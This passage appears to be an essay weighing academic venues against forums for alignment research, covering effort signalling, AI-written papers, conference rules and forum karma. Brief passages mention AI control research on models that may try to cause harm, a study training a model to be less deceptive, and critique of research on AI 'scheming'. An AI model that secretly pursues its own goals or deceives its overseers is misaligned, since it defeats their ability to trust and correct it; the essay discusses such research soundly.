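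Reviewers sometimes come to favour a conceptual paper they first doubted. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a single framework for many existing ways of learning from human feedback. Its reviewers at first wondered whether it was much more than a literature review. After the authors responded, the reviewers decided that it improved understanding of how the existing methods compare and was "sufficiently novel and useful", and the NeurIPS conference accepted it. Here too, the argument was about whether the insight was new and important, and there is no sign that anyone wanted more labour.

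Pressure from reviewers can also make a paper less informative without making it longer. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a researcher says their early paper on assistance never mentions the framework that inspired it. The researcher calls this a serious problem and thinks the omission was an overreaction to reviewers at the ICLR conference in 2018.

Together, the two papers are weak evidence for the effort aesthetic. If reviewers rewarded effort for its own sake, the proofs and code in the assistance paper should have helped it, but reviewers panned it. Byrnes can say that they wanted even more effort. But the theory fits any outcome if it attributes publication to effort and a bad reception to too little of it. A proper test would keep the content the same and change only how much skill or labour the work appears to have taken.

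### When effort becomes cheap

The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson reported an experiment of roughly this kind in "The nonsense math effect" (2012). He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two abstracts from published papers. He added a sentence to one abstract containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. People with degrees in fields such as the humanities and social sciences tended to rate an abstract more highly when it included the equation, while people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

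This partly supports Byrnes, because the equation could only have made the abstracts worse. But Eriksson's participants weren't reviewing for a journal, and one equation is a sign of technical skill more than of effort. Most reviewers of a machine learning paper would also belong to the group that wasn't impressed. People who can't check the mathematics are most at risk of being misled, and in alignment these might include some donors and officials.

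Readers also have a respectable reason to pay attention to effort, because it can carry information about the author. Suppose any researcher would work up to 10 weeks for a publication, and that a long formal paper takes 4 weeks for someone who understands the subject and 15 for someone who doesn't. Only researchers who understand the subject would write one, so a reviewer can infer that the author understands it. As with prestigious papers in the lemons problem, the inference holds even if the length is no use to readers.

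Now suppose AI cuts the effort to 1 for the researcher who understands and 2 for the one who doesn't. The reward then exceeds the effort for both, so both write long formal papers, and the reviewer can no longer tell them apart. Gymnastics judges would respond by asking for something harder, but asking for a hundred pages instead of thirty helps little if AI can write those too.

Complex writing used to be a fairly good sign of a paper's quality, but it has become a bad one in papers written with AI help. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in "Scientific production in the era of large language models", studied papers on three large sites where researchers post work before publication. Researchers who started using language models posted about a third more papers on one site and over half more on the other two. Among papers that showed no sign of AI help, those with more complex writing were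 more likely to be published in a journal. Among papers that AI had probably helped to write, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have changed their rules in response. In "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a careless one can hurt their reputations. Each also needs a video of an author explaining the work. Despite the limit, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

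The video is a new hard-to-fake signal to replace the old one. Explaining a proof aloud is fairly easy for someone who understands it and harder for someone who doesn't, at least until people learn to recite AI-written explanations. The video is also closer to what Byrnes wants, since a clear ten-minute explanation is often more useful to other people than twenty extra pages.

The kind of effort that Shah defended loses much less of its value when the work becomes easy to do. A correct proof supports its theorem just as well if a machine wrote it in an afternoon, and a reader can still run a program that took no effort to write.

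## Should alignment researchers write for academic venues?

An alignment researcher outside a university can post a result on LessWrong, or on its more selective companion site, the Alignment Forum, the day they finish it. Turning the same result into a conference paper can take weeks. Byrnes publicly argued about this choice at least twice before he wrote the 2024 essay. Both times he resisted a general push towards academia, though he never told everyone to avoid it.

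### Where the work should be done

The first exchange began in March 2022 with *The role of academia in AI Safety*, in which PabloAMC (2022) urged EA Forum readers to make AI safety a respected academic field, with independent research as the exception. PabloAMC admitted that academia is slow and bureaucratic and that its peer review is often poor, but argued that the rest of the world relies on it to tell knowledge from quackery. PabloAMC also argued that having to get a paper accepted forces researchers to offer a concrete solution to a concrete problem.

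Byrnes replied that this conflated several claims. He thought it would obviously be good if more academics did useful safety work. He also thought it would be good if the field had well-defined problems that journals and the NSF could recognise, but said nobody had kept the field vague on purpose. He objected to moving people and projects into universities as a general policy. An existing professor may be well placed to do safety research at a university, but someone without the right credentials isn't. He proposed choosing case by case between universities, companies, nonprofits and independent work, and PabloAMC agreed.

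He was more suspicious of general gifts to universities. He expected that a university given money for a professorship in AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to its press releases. He preferred to fund particular projects, which a donor can compare with projects elsewhere.

Jaime Sevilla, another participant, suggested that the forum community state problems precisely and leave academics to solve them. Byrnes doubted that academics were better even at well-defined problems. His main example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is doing internally. He thought Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made much of the progress in that field. Sevilla answered that the example was too narrow, because academics had produced SHAP and LIME,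 two well-known methods for explaining a model's outputs.

Sevilla also thought that academia and industry keep advancing even with many mediocre people in them, while the forum community's successes depended on a few exceptional people. If so, an approach that suits Olah or Byrnes may be a bad choice for the thousandth person to join the field.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about imperfect targets. Simon Skade argued that academia might take a hundred years to solve alignment when the world needs a solution in ten, and that pressure to publish steers people towards small problems they can finish on current systems. PabloAMC accepted that some of this would happen, but thought it would still be better than being unable to measure much progress at all. Whether it would be better depends on how closely the small problems resemble the real one. Lukas Gloor pointed out that a watered-down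 problem can make people think alignment is easier than it is.

### Actual progress and legible progress

The second exchange followed a post by David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) recounted conversations with safety researchers outside academia and the big companies. When he told them to publish at machine learning conferences, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Krueger thought they were missing out on strangers with valuable expertise, just as machine learning researchers were starting to take the risks seriously. He suggested making their funding conditional on legible outputs.

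He added, cynically by his own account, that not publishing creates a moat, because anyone who wants to join the research has to talk to the people doing it, and nobody more skilled arrives to trash it. This was the weakest part of his case. One reader pointed out that forum posts are free to read, while many journal articles aren't. Daniel Kokotajlo had a simpler explanation. He said that writing in academic style and dealing with reviewers is boring, so people either judge the burden correctly or exaggerate it.

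Byrnes replied to Krueger by distinguishing "actual progress" from "legible signs of progress", meaning outputs that outsiders can recognise and reward. The legible signs bring grants, jobs and status, so everyone has a reason to put too much effort into them and too little into actual progress. He thought that for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would halve how much they figured out and explained to colleagues. The loss could be much larger if aiming for a conference also changed what they chose to work on.

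This distinction favours forums less clearly than it seems to. Krueger was addressing people who got their money and reputation from the alignment community. Their peers easily recognise a well-received forum post as a sign of progress, while a conference paper may bring them very little, so they could easily write too few papers even if academics write too many.

Byrnes argued that good alignment ideas would reach the machine learning community through safety researchers in computer science departments, who talk to that community all the time. He wanted most alignment researchers to be like climate modellers, who spend most of their time working with other climate modellers, in their own jargon, and leave popular books to whoever likes writing them. But climate modellers also publish in journals that physicists and statisticians can read. And Byrnes's approach depends on a handful of professors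 noticing a good post and having time to translate it for the machine learning community.

Byrnes also defended his own decision not to publish in academic venues. He had by then worked on alignment full time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, and he said the decision wasn't even close. His work was closer to neuroscience than to machine learning, and he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on papers. Sometimes he read a neuroscience paper in detail and contacted its author, who remarked that he might be the first person to read it that closely apart from close collaborators and the referees.

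David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, told Byrnes that he was unusually proactive for a member of the community. *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, which collects Manheim's side of the thread, also notes that Byrnes has a PhD and many others don't. An early-career researcher with no PhD will struggle to be taken seriously without some other legible record.

Manheim argued more broadly that publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who weigh only their own costs and benefits will publish too little. Manheim also argued that researchers can easily tell themselves they are making real progress when reviewers would quickly show that the work is incomplete or duplicates something the researchers hadn't heard of.

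The public-good argument supports clear writing that people can find, and a good forum post meets that standard too. The argument about duplication is a better reason for outside review, because researchers can't discover what they haven't read by thinking harder. Manheim conceded that a review or restatement of old work can still be valuable, which is much of what Byrnes argued about novelty a year later.

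### What a paper costs

The dispute is partly about how much time academic papers take. Manheim and a co-author, Issa Rice, gave figures for one paper that began as a forum post. Rice guessed that writing the post had taken under 20 hours, not counting most of the reading and thinking, which had happened earlier. Turning it into a paper took Rice another 89 logged hours. Manheim estimated spending 20 to 60 more, and put the total closer to 150. Manheim thought the extra text, figures and citations improved the work, but that the scholarly style and the struggle with page margins did not.

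Suppose a project takes 150 hours and turning it into a paper takes another 150. Byrnes's factor of two would then apply to a researcher who turns every project into a paper, because they would finish half as many projects. If they converted only the best project in five, five projects would take 900 hours instead of 750, and output would fall by a sixth. Waiting until projects are finished to choose which to convert would also reduce the other danger, that researchers choose projects with a conference in mind.

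The benefits are harder to count. Manheim had earlier pushed to turn a forum post on Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim at it) into a paper. The paper received seven citations in its first year and 50 more afterwards, but nobody can say how many people would have used the post alone.

Both men liked the easier option of putting a paper on arXiv, the site where machine learning researchers share work before peer review, though Manheim had the reservation that authors get less feedback that way. Posting there is also a little harder than uploading a forum post. Participants disagreed about how strict the site's moderators were, but some posts needed a lot of rewriting to be accepted.

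### What outside readers need

Byrnes told Krueger that an alignment researcher who can write a conference paper can also write a blog post without the community's jargon, and that the post is about as likely to reach machine learning readers. Two commenters on *Publish or perish* were less encouraging. One had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others said the articles had too little connection to code or mathematics for them to judge, or even to call wrong. The other commenter, a machine learning researcher, had found academic writing incredibly frustrating as a graduate student but often found LessWrong research even harder to understand.

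The complaint about code and mathematics resembles advice from the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is useless until it "cashes out" in code or theorems, and that they will have to produce these themselves. He makes a partial exception for threat modelling, the study of how AI might lead to catastrophe, and accepts that senior researchers with hands-on experience may be able to work mainly at a high level.

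Ngo's advice is about research more than venues, since a forum post can contain a theorem. The wireheading example supports him to some extent. Demski's few sentences were right, but a formal treatment was needed to reveal the choice that decides whether the agent accepts correction. Ngo also shares some of Byrnes's suspicion of technical display. He warns that mathematics or complicated algorithms can hide the lack of a good intuition behind a research direction.

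Rohin Shah, first author of the assistance paper, now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. He has given a talk called "How to theorize so empiricists will listen". In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said that a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that changing one thing can unexpectedly upset others. He said outsiders who want a company to adopt their idea should therefore explain exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else the company cares about. For his own team, he increasingly wants people who will get the obvious thing done, rather than those who want to find the ideal solution "and write a cool research paper about it".

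Shah said the outside research that had helped most was the nonprofit Redwood Research's work on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be trying to cause harm. The basic idea wasn't new to him, because DeepMind had always planned to monitor its systems. He valued Redwood's distinction between trusted and untrusted models and its method for comparing the safety and usefulness of different safeguards. Byrnes thinks academics undervalue this kind of contribution, a clearer breakdown of something people already half knew. But Redwood published it as a paper, with a way to test the safeguards, so it also supports Ngo's argument.

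### Do forums judge better?

In a comment on the 2024 essay, Seth Herd, who had spent 23 years in academic cognitive psychology and neuroscience, argued that the Alignment Forum had already solved a surprising number of the problems Byrnes describes. The forum accepts work of any length or format, publicly records when someone contributed an idea, and gives each post and author a score, called karma, based on readers' votes.

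Herd thinks this changes the incentive to criticise. A scientist who criticises a prominent theory in a journal annoys everyone who likes the theory and gains little. On the forum, other readers can reward the criticism immediately. Byrnes's unpublishable discovery that one side of an old controversy had been right would earn at least some votes there.

However, karma still measures whether a researcher has impressed their peers, and more people can see it than a referee's report. Herd says the system works only in a closed community of experts, which is why he praised the Alignment Forum and not LessWrong. One drawback of a closed community is that newcomers must first win the trust of existing members.

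Another commenter, LGS, thought that LessWrong rewards effort even more than academia does, because it is "virtually impossible" for a short post to score highly there. Byrnes replied with the scores of five of his own posts. Two posts on social status had taken him about a month of full-time work and had 71 and 36 points. Three others had taken a few hours each and had 57, 60 and, for the essay itself, 121 points. The quick posts averaged about 79 points, compared with about 54 for the slow ones.

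Five posts are enough to show that a month of work doesn't guarantee a high score, but not that readers ignore effort, because the slow and quick posts differed in other ways. Byrnes says the slow ones were full of boring technical details, while the quick ones had stories and wild speculation. Without the essay, the quick posts' average also drops to 58.5, hardly different from that of the slow ones. And LGS was talking about length, not hours of work. Three later posts on Byrnes's profile page, all from January 2025, don't settle the matter either. A three-minute read had 138 points, a 31-minute read had 156 and a 60-minute read had 68.

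Byrnes's explanation of what earns karma is more damaging to the forum than LGS's charge. To earn it, he recommends a clickbait title, an ongoing hot debate, an easy read and support for the community's existing beliefs. He thinks that a comprehensive literature review would lower a post's score. If he is right, LessWrong has a topicality aesthetic of its own and is less receptive than a journal to the checking that would catch duplicated work. Byrnes tells people to ignore karma and ask whether their former self would have learned a lot from the post. That is good advice for somebody with a salary, but karma also affects how many people read a post, as another commenter pointed out.

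Byrnes reviewed an alignment paper as an anonymous referee, then decided to post the review under his own name. It appears in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*. The researchers had trained a language model to have similar internal activity when answering questions about itself and about others, hoping to make it less deceptive. After this training, the model no longer sent a burglar to the wrong room in one test. This didn't surprise Byrnes, since a model trained to treat two questions alike will naturally give the same answer to both.

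One of the researchers replied that the training was symmetric, so it could just as well have made both answers dishonest, and that Byrnes had misdescribed what they trained on. Byrnes admitted the second point and added a warning to his review, but stood by its main argument. Another reader, Alex Turner, objected that nobody had run experiments to support a "famous dictum" that Byrnes had relied on, and Byrnes conceded that he should have phrased it more carefully. Confidential refereeing would have kept Turner out of the discussion. But Byrnes wrote the review because somebody asked him to, and it took him a day. Forums have no regular way of getting an expert to do that for a paper by unknown authors.

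One reader of the essay wondered why Open Philanthropy didn't found a journal for true and useful work that other journals reject. The journal could start as a last resort and gain status over time. The lemons problem would be a serious obstacle, because employers would at first see a paper there mainly as evidence that other journals had rejected it.

### Is the field too closed?

In a later review of Krueger's post, Manheim saw significant movement towards clearer writing and academic publication over the previous two years. Academics have also moved towards safety. In Transformer's late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The article nevertheless argues that safety researchers have built their own system of training, funding and publication, and that their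 ideas don't get enough scrutiny.

The main argument for skipping academic venues is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Machine learning academics have partly stopped waiting for conferences too. Adam Gleave of the nonprofit FAR.AI says that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins. Reviewing has also become so bad that ICML, one of the largest conferences, has had to condemn reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviews.

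Byrnes used mechanistic interpretability in 2022 to show how well people could do outside academia, but the article also presents it as a cautionary example. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to the field ignore mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods, which is the duplication Manheim had warned about. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

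Whether or not Hendrycks is right about the research, he is describing a fashion much like the ones Byrnes saw in physics, and it spread largely through companies and donors. Money is concentrated enough to make this plausible. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

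The article's other main example is "Lessons from a Chimp", a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They note that a small, overlapping group writes most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that this group belongs to a tight-knit community that already expects very powerful AI soon. People who are sincerely worried may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk seriously and want better evidence about it.

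The comparison is a fair warning about groupthink, but it gives less support to the idea that academic publication is the cure. The ape researchers were academics, and in 1969 *Science* published a famous early report on Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned signs. The best-known correction came ten years later from Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had tried to teach sign language to another chimpanzee, Nim. He reviewed his own videotapes and found that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers.
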